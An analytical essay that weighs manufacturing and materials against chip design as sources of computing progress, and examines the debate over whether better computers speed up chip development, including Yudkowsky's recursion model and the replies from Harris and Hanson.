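The estimate therefore holds, and even rises a little. Magee's percentages were probably logarithmic rates already. Ordinary growth of 50% a year for forty years gives only about an 11-million-fold increase, far short of a billionfold. The natural logarithm of a billion, divided by forty, is 0.52, or about 50%. Reading the 50% and the 42% as ordinary annual growth still gives 69%.

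The arithmetic is therefore the strong part of the argument. The result depends little on Moore's recollection that device design accounted for four doublings, since each further doubling credited to design lowers the share due to materials and processes by only about 3 percentage points. That share would fall below half only if design accounted for about ten doublings.

The classification is much weaker. Besides inorganic chemistry and crystalline materials, the list from Walsh and colleagues includes batch processing, controlled-environment processing and the ability to operate at large scale, which are skills in running a big, clean factory and only partly in materials science. The list does not include lithography separately, so its contribution is credited to materials by default. The 40,000-fold reduction in the transistor's area by 2007 amounts to some 15 doublings. If all of these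 are credited to the optics and mechanics of the printing machines, materials and other processes are left with fewer than 6 of the 30 doublings, or just under 20%. That would give too little credit to the chemists who made the resists and thin films, but it shows that Magee's method can produce any figure from about 20% to 70%, depending on how the credit for shrinking the transistor is divided.

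Magee also assumes that twice as many transistors means twice as much computing for the money. Chip designers usually expect less. Pollack's rule, an observation by Intel's Fred Pollack, holds that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its complexity, so doubling the transistors makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. But smaller transistors also switch faster, and a transistor count doesn't measure that. The first error overstates the gain in computing and the second understates it, but they may not cancel.

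Magee presented the work as part of a Chemical Heritage Foundation project to document and publicize the benefits of materials innovation. Robert Gore, the chairman of the materials company W. L. Gore & Associates, funded the project. Magee's generous classification suits the sponsor, though this is no reason to doubt his calculations.

The estimate ends in 2005, around when voltages stopped falling. Magee suspected that the share due to materials had been growing for a few decades, though he called this finding more speculative.

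### Ordinary processors

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and estimated how fast each old design would run if a newer factory made it. It sped up the old design's clock by the same factor as a standard logic gate speeds up between the two manufacturing processes. Main memory sits outside the chip and doesn't speed up with it, so a faster processor would waste more time waiting for data. To correct for this, the paper gave the old design four times as much on-chip memory for each doubling of its clock speed. Any remaining gap between the old processor and a real new one had to come from design or software.

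Faster gates and better design contributed nearly equally to the growth in processor performance after Intel's 386 of 1985. Design and software together improved performance about a hundredfold. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 megahertz.

Some of that hundredfold improvement came from software. On one of the test programs, Libquantum, scores rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, improved. Excluding the software gains would raise manufacturing's share to somewhat above half.

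Materials account for only part of the gain from manufacturing. Paul Farrar put the share due to new materials and the work of integrating them, as opposed to shrinking, at over 60% for IBM's 65-nanometer generation. *Improved Materials Dominate Chip Evolution* gives a share nearly as high for 90 nanometers. If half of a processor's improvement comes from manufacturing, and 60% of that half comes from new materials and their integration, then materials account for about 30% of the whole. This calculation is crude because it combines a 25-year average with one executive's figure for a single generation, when shrinking had just become unusually unrewarding. The result would presumably be lower for earlier generations.

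### AI chips

The estimate least favorable to materials comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. In a keynote, Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally showed that the peak speed at which one of the company's chips runs a trained neural network had risen a thousandfold in ten years, and that the manufacturing process was responsible for a factor of about 2.5. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 chip, for a total of about 5,000 in twelve years:

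| Source of the gain | Factor over 10 years | Factor over 12 years | Share of doublings over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros ("sparsity") | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Chip size | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

Shorter numbers help so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. An 8-bit multiplier is about a sixteenth the size of a 32-bit one, so about sixteen fit in the same space.

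Complex instructions save energy. Before doing any arithmetic, a processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. A simple multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for the arithmetic. Nvidia therefore added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. One of these uses over 100 picojoules for arithmetic with about the same overhead, so the overhead is only around a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

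The process factor covers five steps of manufacturing technology, from 28 nanometers to 4, but is smaller than the gain from either of these design changes. According to a summary of a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally still attributes the 5,000-fold gain mostly to number formats, complex instructions, sparsity and joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

As a chip designer, Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion, much as a materials company has in Magee's. The measure counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, although the 4-bit result is far less precise and unusable for many tasks outside AI. The factor for sparsity applies only to networks in which programmers have made half of the stored values zero. The largest source of gain, the use of shorter numbers, is nearly exhausted, because 4 bits can be halved only twice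 more.

Charles Leiserson and colleagues took the case against crediting manufacturing further in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). They rewrote a simple program for multiplying two large matrices, cutting its running time on the same computer from seven hours to under half a second, a speedup of more than 60,000 times. Most of that is software, which the definition of hardware progress excludes, but the example shows how hard the boundary is to draw. A good part of the speedup came from using the processor's parallel cores and its instructions for handling several numbers at once, which were already in the chip but which the original program did not use.

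### Holding the transistors constant

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Dally's when they studied other specialized chips. They used the data sheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 graphics processors to build a model that predicts a chip's speed from its size, power limit and manufacturing process. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted. The ratio measures how much better designers had become at using a given set of transistors.

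Chips for mining Bitcoin, which only repeat one fixed calculation, are a striking example. Their performance per square millimeter rose 510-fold between late 2012 and mid-2016. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of only 1.7, so transistor manufacturing supplied 92% of the doublings in performance.

Bitcoin miners were catching up with the state of the art by buying manufacturing processes that already existed, so the 307-fold figure does not measure chipmakers' progress over those roughly four years. The first Bitcoin chips used a 130-nanometer process, which was already old, and at one point miners jumped from 110 nanometers to 28 in fifteen months. The case shows how much a decade or more of manufacturing progress helps a task whose design hardly changes.

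Graphics chips followed a similar pattern. Their performance and energy efficiency in games rose 13- to 16-fold between the 65-nanometer and 16-nanometer generations. Design's contribution to these gains ranged from nothing to a factor of 1.6. The throughput of video-decoding chips rose up to 64-fold, yet the best ones used their transistors slightly less well than the oldest chip in the comparison.

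Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after purchase. Speed on one well-known network rose about 24-fold within two generations of the manufacturing process, and the gain from design was as much as 6-fold. The researchers expected the improvement to level off as the field matured. They explain in a post for SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, that there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a given calculation, and designers benefit from finding a good one only once. Designers soon run out of ideas for the applications that gain most from a special chip, which are stable, popular and built around a simple repeated calculation.

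In Bitcoin mining, the move from ordinary processors to purpose-built chips brought a roughly thousandfold gain. After that, further improvement depended almost entirely on better transistors.

### Why the shares differ

Expressed in doublings, the estimates look like this:

| Source | Chips and period | Measure | Share from manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magee | All computers, 1965–2005 | Instructions per second per dollar | 70% |
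| Danowitz and colleagues | Ordinary processors, 1985 to about 2011 | Speed on standard test programs | about 50% |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff | Graphics chips, 65 nm to 16 nm | Performance and efficiency in games | over 80% |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff | Bitcoin chips, 2012–2016 | Calculations per second per mm² | 92% |
| Dally | AI chips, 2012–2024 | Peak operations per second | 13% |

Part of the spread arises because the estimates measure progress differently. Kressel argues in *The end of Moore's Law?* that no reliable general measure of progress in computing exists, because computing systems vary so much in size and purpose. Magee's measure is the only one of the five that includes price, so a cheaper transistor counts as progress even if it is no faster. This increases the share credited to manufacturing. Dally measures peak speed at whatever precision the chip supports, which increases the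 share credited to design.

The kind of work a chip does also matters. An ordinary processor has to run any program, so its designers can't shorten its numbers to 4 bits or assume that it will mostly multiply matrices. AI chips were a new field in 2012. Nvidia's designers started from chips meant for graphics and scientific computing, which used long numbers and simple instructions, so there was a lot of waste to remove. Graphics was already a mature field, and Bitcoin mining matured within a year or two.

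The period measured also matters, because shrinking transistors improved chips more in the Dennard years than it has since. In 2012, the first year of Dally's chart, the cost of a transistor began to fall more slowly than Moore had predicted, according to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*. Gains in density slowed a few years later, and processor designers had to look for performance elsewhere. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* draws the same contrast with a generation ago, when engineers could essentially rely on the physics of smaller chips. The low share for manufacturing since 2012 therefore partly reflects better design and partly slower progress in manufacturing. This slowdown does not make materials less important to future progress, and if anything suggests that they are where progress has become difficult.

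### Dividing the credit

All of these shares rest on an assumption that is often false, namely that the contributions are independent.

Suppose new factories make a chip's gates ten times as fast, and new designs do ten times as much work with each tick of the clock. Together they make the chip 100 times as fast. Counting doublings gives each of them half the credit, because each contributes about 3.3 of the 6.6 doublings. Measuring each by the speed lost without it would give shares that add up to 180%, because removing either one would leave the chip only 10 times as fast, a loss of 90%.

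That works as long as each improvement would have been possible without the other. In ordinary processors this was plainly not so. While design was making them a hundred times as fast, the number of transistors on a chip grew 16,000-fold, according to Danowitz and colleagues, and designers spent the extra transistors on larger on-chip memories, on executing several instructions at once and on guessing which instruction would come next. The square root of 16,000 is about 126. By Pollack's rule, then, the whole hundredfold gain is about what designers usually get from that many more transistors. (The match is rough, because some of the transistors went into additional cores, which do little for a single program.)

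In the extreme case, none of the new designs would have fitted on a chip from 1985. If the new process comes first and the designs second, each adds a hundredfold and gets half the credit. If the designs come first, they add nothing until the process arrives, so the process gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives manufacturing 75%. This is a well-established way to divide a joint product, but it is a convention, and no measurement of the chips could show that 75% is right and 50% wrong.

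The same difficulty affects Dally's breakdown. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, about 29 times as many, but Dally's factors for process and chip size multiply to only 6. His process factor seems to cover just the improvement in a given circuit and to leave out most of the benefit of having more circuits. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026), an analysis of future accelerators, attributes a decade of specialized chips in its abstract to rising transistor density and stalled voltages, which together left designers with far more transistors to devote to particular tasks.

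Still, design gains depend much less on newer manufacturing in AI chips than in ordinary processors. A multiplier for short numbers needs fewer transistors than one for long numbers, so designers could have adopted it on an old process. Google did something close to this with its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, which used a 28-nanometer process, the same generation as the K20X. Fuchs and Wentzlaff cite Google's finding that the chip improved the energy efficiency of neural networks 80-fold over ordinary processors. If manufacturing had stopped improving in 2012, AI chips would still have improved a great deal for a while.

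So premise (1) is hard to defend for AI chips since 2012, even with generous credit for the transistors that designers needed. It is more plausible for general computing over forty years, where manufacturing probably deserves more than half of the credit. Materials science as defined in the argument, without the optics and mechanics of lithography, deserves a smaller share that nobody has measured well.

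### A test case: Huawei

China's chip industry is close to a test of how well good designers can do without the best factories, which can't be worked out from shares of past progress. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei is the country's leading designer of AI chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement until after 2030.

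Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. Epoch AI's full analysis compares about 1.5 million Huawei chips with 5.9 million Nvidia chips, with each Huawei chip delivering roughly a seventh as much computing power on paper. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They note that China has abundant energy, and attribute Huawei's lag in both chip performance and efficiency to the export controls.

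Transistor density accounts for less than a factor of two in the sevenfold gap. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, fits 224 million. The sevenfold gap is with an earlier Nvidia chip, the B300, which uses a less dense process than Rubin. The B300 also has about twice as much silicon in its processing dies as Huawei's chip, which explains another factor of two. Epoch AI attributes the remaining factor of at least 1.7 to things like clock speed, power and the design of the circuits that multiply matrices. Some of these also depend on the process, but Huawei's designers may be behind Nvidia's on others.

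The difference in size is partly a result of manufacturing. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For its successor, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimeters each. According to Epoch AI, it did this because a large die is more likely to contain a defect, which makes smaller dies a better choice on a less mature process.

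This history also makes Horinger a less clean test than it seems. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site runs on the 910C and the older 910B and has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If TSMC made some of the site's processors, part of its computing power came from factories that Huawei has since lost access to.

Design can make up some of the difference. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the current generation and the one due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, so most of the gain will have to come from putting more silicon into each package. Huawei also connects more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it intends to stack layers of circuits from 2030. All of these methods need more silicon or more difficult assembly, so they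 still depend on manufacturing. Nvidia can use the same methods with better transistors, and it plans to stack its circuits two years earlier than Huawei.

As evidence for premise (1), the case points to machines more than to materials. SMIC lacks more advanced lithography machines. It could print finer patterns with its existing ones by exposing each layer several times, but that slows production and raises costs. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that SMIC lacks a substance or that a better search for new materials would help it. The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, rather than processors. China's largest memory maker is only beginning to produce it in quantity. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

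Lithography machines rely heavily on materials science, from their multilayer mirrors to the resist they expose. But knowing what the mirrors are made of has not enabled anyone in China to build the machine. The difficulty lies in making such parts precisely enough and getting thousands of them to work together. The case also shows only that good manufacturing equipment is necessary, not that it is the main source of progress. A fair comparison of manufacturing and design would also need the reverse case, a country with TSMC's factories but no access to good chip designers, and there has been no such country.

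## The difference between helping progress and speeding it up

Nobody could develop a modern chip without computers. That doesn't refute (3), because engineers can depend completely on a tool that never makes them any faster. People who say that computers help to make better computers may mean any of three things:

- *Necessary:* without computers about as good as today's, engineers could not develop the next generation at all.
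- *Sustaining:* better computers keep the pace of progress from falling as the work gets harder.
- *Accelerating:* better computers make the pace rise.

Conclusion (3) denies only that computers accelerate progress by much. It is compatible with the other two claims.

### Why the claims come apart

Computers can be necessary for progress in chipmaking without sustaining its pace. In 2013 Intel was printing features as small as 22 nanometers with light that had a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which works only if a computer first distorts the pattern on the mask to make up for the blur. EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013) reports that one Intel processor had 60 layers, and that the 20 most complex needed up to 30,000 processor cores for this job, which no team could do by hand. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that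 Intel's computing capacity for chip design kept growing and by 2017 was about twelve times its 2009 level. Yet Fortune (2017) reported that Intel had slowed down in introducing smaller-scale chips. The extra computing may have made the slowdown milder, but it did not prevent it.

Computers can also sustain the pace without raising it. Achuthan notes in *Optimizing Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Cost* that each step of checking a design takes longer as chips become more complex. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, six of them spent on simulations, and the amount of simulation doubles with each generation. If computers also double in speed each generation, every generation takes 24 months. If computers don't get faster, the next three generations take 30, 42 and 66 months. Better computers make a large difference in this example, but the pace stays at 24 months, just as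 it would if simulation were trivial and computers contributed almost nothing. So we can't tell how much computers contribute from the historical pace alone; we also need to estimate what the pace would have been with different computers.

Speeding up one step also does little to speed up the whole process. When Intel built its first high-performance cluster for tape-out, that step went from taking 25 days for its first 65-nanometer processor to 10 days for its first 45-nanometer one, according to Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design*. If a generation takes two years, the 15 days saved are about 2% of it.

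### The bond and the ten-year test

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) argues that the loop from computers to better computers is weak. It begins with a parable about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. Urged to invest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. The friend has used earnings to raise future earnings, which is a loop of sorts, but it operates only once, so income rises to $100,500 and stays there.

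Next the friend offers to buy a $100 bond every year, regardless of how much money the friend has. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine $10,000 falling out of the sky. The windfall would raise the later earnings of someone who invests half of any money they find, but not of someone who always buys $100 of bonds. A person who reinvests 0.1% of all earnings has a lasting loop, but it is so weak that its effects take a very long time to appear. With $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and 80% of the interest reinvested, wealth *y* follows d*y*/d*t* = 0.8 × 0.05 × *y*, with *t* in years. It grows as $100,000 × e^(0.04*t*) and doubles about every 17 years.

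Yudkowsky calls a loop strong if large increases in the accumulated total repeatedly produce large increases in the rate of growth. A compiler that optimizes its own code does not qualify, because it makes itself faster once and then has nothing further to improve.

To apply the test to chips, Yudkowsky proposed two thought experiments. In one, Intel's engineers have to work with computers from 1998, ten years out of date. In the other, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they can use the machines but can't learn how to build them. In the version of Moore's law Yudkowsky used, computing power doubled every 18 months. He guessed that doubling would take about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He did not think that the speed or price of computing limited Intel's research, and he assumed that Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories.

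At that rate, computing power doubles 6.7 times in ten years, which is about a hundredfold increase. So the guess is that a hundredfold change in computing power would change the pace of progress by only about 6%.

Oddly, though, the guess is a one-month change in both directions. Suppose computing takes one of the 18 months. Computers a hundred times as fast would save nearly all of that month, so the doubling would take about 17 months. But computers a hundred times slower would stretch that month to a hundred, and the doubling would take 117 months. To keep it to 19, Intel would have to simplify its simulations or buy many more machines. When the commenter GenericThinker objected that 1998 computers could not simulate the latest chips, Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of old machines, which would still cost an insignificant fraction of its income.

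Intel has published enough to check this roughly. On its own design work, Intel found a server from about 2017 up to 24 times as fast as one from about 2006, so ten years of progress gave less than a hundredfold speedup. EnterpriseTech reports that Intel spent several tens of millions of dollars a year on servers for chip design. It spent about four times as much on design software, whose price depended on the number of servers. Buying 24 times as many servers would have cost about a billion dollars a year, and the software several billion more unless its sellers cut their prices. Intel might have managed that, but it is a significant sum. Yudkowsky's guess is therefore more plausible for future computers than for past ones. Losing ten years of computing progress would probably hurt much more than gaining ten years would help.

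### Researchers who run on their own chips

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines engineers who are software running on the chips they make. He says this scenario is unrealistic. It also assumes that the rest of the economy runs on the same chips, that robots supply equally fast hands and sensors, and that no physical limit interferes.

In the ordinary world, computing speed *s* grows exponentially with calendar time *t*. With a suitable unit of time, *s* = e^*t*. Yudkowsky supposes that progress really depends on *y*, the amount of working time that researchers experience, so that *s* = e^*y*. Human researchers always think at the same speed, so for them *y* and *t* are the same, and history fits both formulas equally well. But researchers who run on chips experience more time per calendar month as the chips improve:

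d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*

To solve this, move the *y* terms to one side, which gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*, and integrate both sides. The result is −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, where *C* is a constant, and therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

As *t* approaches *C*, *y* becomes infinite, so the researchers have infinite working time and make infinitely many improvements before the fixed date *C*.

The same result follows from counting doublings. The first takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take them only nine calendar months, the 18 after that take 4.5, and so on:

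18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months

The equation gives an even earlier date, about 26 months (18/ln 2), because in it the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately instead of waiting for the next full doubling.

Yudkowsky notes that infinite computing in a finite time is physically impossible, and that the formula for *s* would have to flatten out somewhere. But he thinks a temporary obstacle would hardly matter. He imagines chips stop improving for ten years from 2020. By then computers would have doubled in speed eight times since 2008 and the researchers would be running 256 times as fast, so ten years of work would take them about two weeks.

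This loop passes the test of the $10,000 from the sky, because if the researchers were given chips from six doublings ahead, progress would immediately become 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky writes, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

The explosion depends largely on the fast robots. Yudkowsky allows that hands and instruments might be the limiting resource, in which case the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'. Suppose that a doubling initially takes 12 months of thought and six months of laboratory work, and that only the thought gets faster, taking half as long each time. Successive doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and can never take less than six. Progress becomes up to three times as fast but does not explode.

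### A reply from Intel

Yudkowsky had invited anyone at Intel to correct him, and Jed Harris, who had worked there, did. Harris had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, where he ran the artificial-intelligence laboratory. He thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power, and that the effect was "not small".

One of his two examples came from chip design. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chains of logic gates allow. Engineers find those chains by simulating the physics of the circuit, and a better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. Computing power usually limits how good the simulation can be. The other example came from the factory. A colleague of Harris's had worked out how to watch a running chip with a scanning electron microscope, using the fact that charges in the chip disturb the beam. The colleague wrote much of the software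 that controlled the beam and the chip and assembled the images. The tool revealed the source of serious faults in the process that nobody had been able to explain. As in Intel's work on the gate insulator, the computer helped to diagnose a fault rather than to search for a material.

Yudkowsky then asked for an estimate of the ten-year test. Harris preferred a slightly different question, in which Intel always has computers from ten years in the future. He was moderately sure that design cycles would then run hundreds of times faster. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the growth in computing power had sustained progress by handling the complexity. In Harris's scenario, it would accelerate progress because Intel would have the computers before the complexity arrived.

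But Harris assumed the effect on process development would be zero. He had never been a process designer, and he knew the work involved many physical experiments, which would mostly not go faster. He called the assumption very conservative.

The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. If the process stayed the same, Intel could redesign roughly the same chip hundreds of times as often, but Harris thought this made little economic sense. He expected Intel to use abundant computing power to simulate much more radical designs instead. These might include chips without a central clock, chips that compute with values other than 0 and 1, and chips that do far more at once, since only about a tenth of a chip's devices changed state in each cycle. With a hundredth of the computing power, Intel would have to design very cautiously, and new designs would appear much more slowly.

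So the two disagreed less than it seemed. Harris expected future computers to have a large effect on how well chips use their transistors, but his assumption implies that they would not speed up growth in the number of transistors at all. If Moore's law means that number, this is an even smaller effect than Yudkowsky's one month. Most materials science takes place in the part of the work that Harris left unchanged. If his assumption about the process were right, his estimate would support (3) for materials but contradict it for chip design.

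Later evidence makes it hard to believe that there was no effect on the process. In *Moore's Law* (2016), Stettler and Krishnapura, two senior Intel engineers, one of them the head of process modeling, describe how transistor simulation changed. Until about 2005, an engineer could simulate a transistor in minutes to hours on a desk-side workstation, using classical physics. In the tiny wire-shaped transistors that Intel was studying for the future, a single stray atom can distort the current, so the simulation has to follow every atom and solve the equations of quantum mechanics. For one such device, computing just ten points on a curve of current against voltage would take nearly 15 years on one processor core, but took about a day on 20,000 cores.

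Stettler and Krishnapura conclude that Moore's law would be impossible without supercomputers. Intel has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the processors for those supercomputers, but the 15 years are a fair argument that this kind of study needs them. The 15 years don't show that supercomputers sped up progress, because Intel needed one to learn about future transistors what it could once learn about existing ones with a workstation.

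### Effects outside Intel

Tyler, whose remark prompted the essay, objected that he had not said the exact words it attributed to him, but he happily took on the position. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on Intel's productivity, but he thought this was the wrong thing to measure, because the chips also help people elsewhere write the software Intel uses, design the other parts of its computers and put useful information on the internet. Another comment on the essay traces the idea to a 1991 lecture by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who called it "self-feeding co-evolution".

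Tyler is right that the ten-year test leaves these effects out. It replaces only Intel's computers, so everything the rest of the world made with newer computers stays available. A test of Tyler's view would put the whole world, including Intel's suppliers, back on 1998 machines, and the loss would surely be greater than one month in 18.

Tyler's evidence is weaker. He thought that steady technical progress showed a self-improving system. But if each generation of computers had made the next one arrive sooner, the doubling time would have shrunk. Moore raised his figure for it from one year to two in 1975, and chipmakers have not returned to one year in the decades since, even as computers took over more and more of the engineering work. Indirect help from computers may still have sustained the pace, if the growing difficulty of the work canceled out any speedup.

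Steady exponential progress can also have other causes. Yudkowsky suggested that buyers may care about the ratio by which a new chip beats the old one, so Intel spends only as much as it needs to reach the usual ratio. Another commenter wondered how much of Moore's law was due to the growing number of researchers. Under either explanation, progress could be exponential even if engineers' computers never improved.

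### Hanson's objection to "recursion"

Yudkowsky used the word "recursion" for what distinguishes the researchers on chips from the bond investor. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the word could mean two things. If it means a process whose growth accelerates, nobody can simply assume that researchers who speed up their own research are an example. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, Intel is an example, but such loops do not always accelerate. Hanson also found the model extremely stark, because it left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

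Yudkowsky answered that recursion was neither of these, but the difference between a system in which *y* = *F*(*t*) and one in which d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). This is precise, but it shows what Hanson meant by "stark". If *F*(*t*) = *t*², which grows far more slowly than an exponential, the second equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*², whose solution also becomes infinite in a finite time. The infinity comes from choosing to feed *y* back into the function with nothing to limit it, and we can learn little about chips from it.

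Hanson also pointed out that Yudkowsky's discussion of Intel contained no differential equations. Yudkowsky asked only whether much better computers would speed up the work tremendously or by a small fraction, and Hanson did not see where to draw the line between the two.

One way to meet this complaint is to treat the strength of the loop as a number. Suppose that, for work of a given difficulty, the pace of progress is proportional to *s*^*b*, where *s* is the computing power available to the engineers. If *b* is 0, computers make no difference to the pace. If *b* is 1, doubling the computing power doubles the pace. The positions in the debate then look like this:

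| Estimate | Effect of computers 100 times as powerful | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, process development | None (assumed) | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, Intel's engineers | Doubling takes 17 months instead of 18 | 0.012 |
| Harris, chip design | Design cycles about 100 times as fast | 1 |
| Yudkowsky, researchers on their own chips | All research 100 times as fast | 1 |

If the work never got harder, any *b* above zero would eventually lead to an explosion, because each doubling would take less time than the one before. But whether the speedup would be noticeable depends on the size of *b*. With *b* = 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. With *b* = 0.012, they would take about 175 years, and the twenty-first doubling would still take 15 months. Hanson was right that no sharp line separates a weak loop from a strong one, but these two are so far apart that the exact position of the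 line hardly matters.

The work does get harder, and diminishing returns to research can cancel the effect of even a large *b*, so Harris could believe in a nearly proportional effect without expecting Moore's law to accelerate explosively.

### What the stall in clock speeds shows

The stall in processor clock speeds in the mid-2000s was a rough test of these claims. If the pace of chip development had depended on how fast a single processor could run a simulation, Moore's law should have faltered soon afterwards, but it did not. According to Stettler and Krishnapura, Intel's processors had 150 million transistors in 2004 and up to 1.35 billion in 2015, and its largest server chip had 5.5 billion.

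Harris had said that Intel could not in general replace faster processors with more of them, because few people can write good software for large numbers of processors. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked him whether Moore's law would then slow down. Harris thought it probably would not, because programmers had learned to spread well-structured calculations over dozens of processors with almost no loss, and in many cases over hundreds. But he thought the software would become harder to change, especially when a new kind of chip broke an assumption made throughout the code.

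In a 2012 online discussion, a skeptical commenter argued that computing could not be the bottleneck, whether or not simulations can run in parallel. If they have to run one step after another, only faster processors help, so progress should have stalled when clock speeds did. If they can run in parallel, Intel could always have bought more machines and got ahead of Moore's law, which it had not done. Harris's view seemed to require parallel software to improve at exactly the rate needed to offset stalled clock speeds, which the skeptic found too much of a coincidence.

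The commenter on the other side answered that it was no coincidence, because chipmakers plan years ahead and had moved to parallel software when faster processors stopped being the cheap option. The commenter also thought a bottleneck could be partial. An engineer who spends 30% of the time waiting for simulations would work about 1.4 times as fast without the wait, so removing it is worth some money, but not an unlimited amount. The skeptic replied that if Intel could have gone faster and chose not to, then computing did not set the pace.

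Intel's own figures suggest that stalled clock speeds held back each long simulation but not the total number it could run. In 2013 most of its design programs still ran on a single core, and when their makers split a logic simulation into eight parallel threads, it ran at best 2.3 times as fast, according to EnterpriseTech. By the formula 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the program that can run in parallel and *s* is the number of threads, *p* is only about 65%, so even unlimited cores would make the simulation less than three times as fast. But Intel ran hundreds of thousands of separate simulations a day, and these can run on separate machines.

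Processor cores continued to improve after clock speeds stalled. From 2009 to 2013, Intel's capacity for design work grew about 3.5-fold with 2.3 times as many cores, so each core did about 50% more work. Figures from Krishnapura and colleagues imply that from 2009 to 2024, capacity grew about 6% a year per core and 30% a year for the whole system, so most of the increase came from adding cores.

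The evidence rules out the idea that the speed of a single processor set the pace of Moore's law, but not Harris's broader view that total computing power matters. Intel's design computing grew 46-fold from 2004 to 2015, according to Stettler and Krishnapura, while the number of transistors on its ordinary processors grew ninefold. We would expect this roughly fivefold difference if sustaining Moore's law required ever more computing, though part of the growth in computing may reflect a larger number of designs.

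Intel's purchases are more informative. Its computing capacity grew quickly on a roughly flat server budget, which it was trying to cut in 2013. If twice the computing had made new chips arrive much sooner, Intel would presumably have bought it, since its business depended on being first. Expanding also meant paying more for design software, but the flat budget still fits Yudkowsky's guess better than Harris's claim that progress is nearly proportional to computing power.

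Intel's later slowdown supports the same conclusion. Its computing capacity kept growing while its new processes came more slowly, and TSMC and Samsung claimed to keep pace with Moore's law at 10, 7 and 5 nanometers, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. All three companies could buy computers on the same world market, so computing power is unlikely to explain why Intel fell behind. However, inferring a lasting limit from one company's trouble is risky. According to Fortune (2024), experts predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2010 and then in 2020, but chipmakers kept shrinking them after both dates.

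### Laboratories at night

Yudkowsky later proposed a simpler test of whether people are the bottleneck in research: check whether the laboratory runs all night and researchers sometimes sit idle waiting for results. If the laboratory runs only from nine to five, researchers who never had to eat or sleep could make the research go at least three times as fast.

Several scientists replied that their laboratories did run all night. One had spent about three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data around the clock. Infinitely fast researchers would have cut the project from about 15 months to 12, a speedup of 1.25 times. Another had waited overnight for computer analyses while writing a thesis, so faster computers would have helped directly. Tyler objected that waiting times are weak evidence of whether people or computers contribute more. Engineers build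 computers to be fast because people are slow, so an idle computer may still have contributed more.

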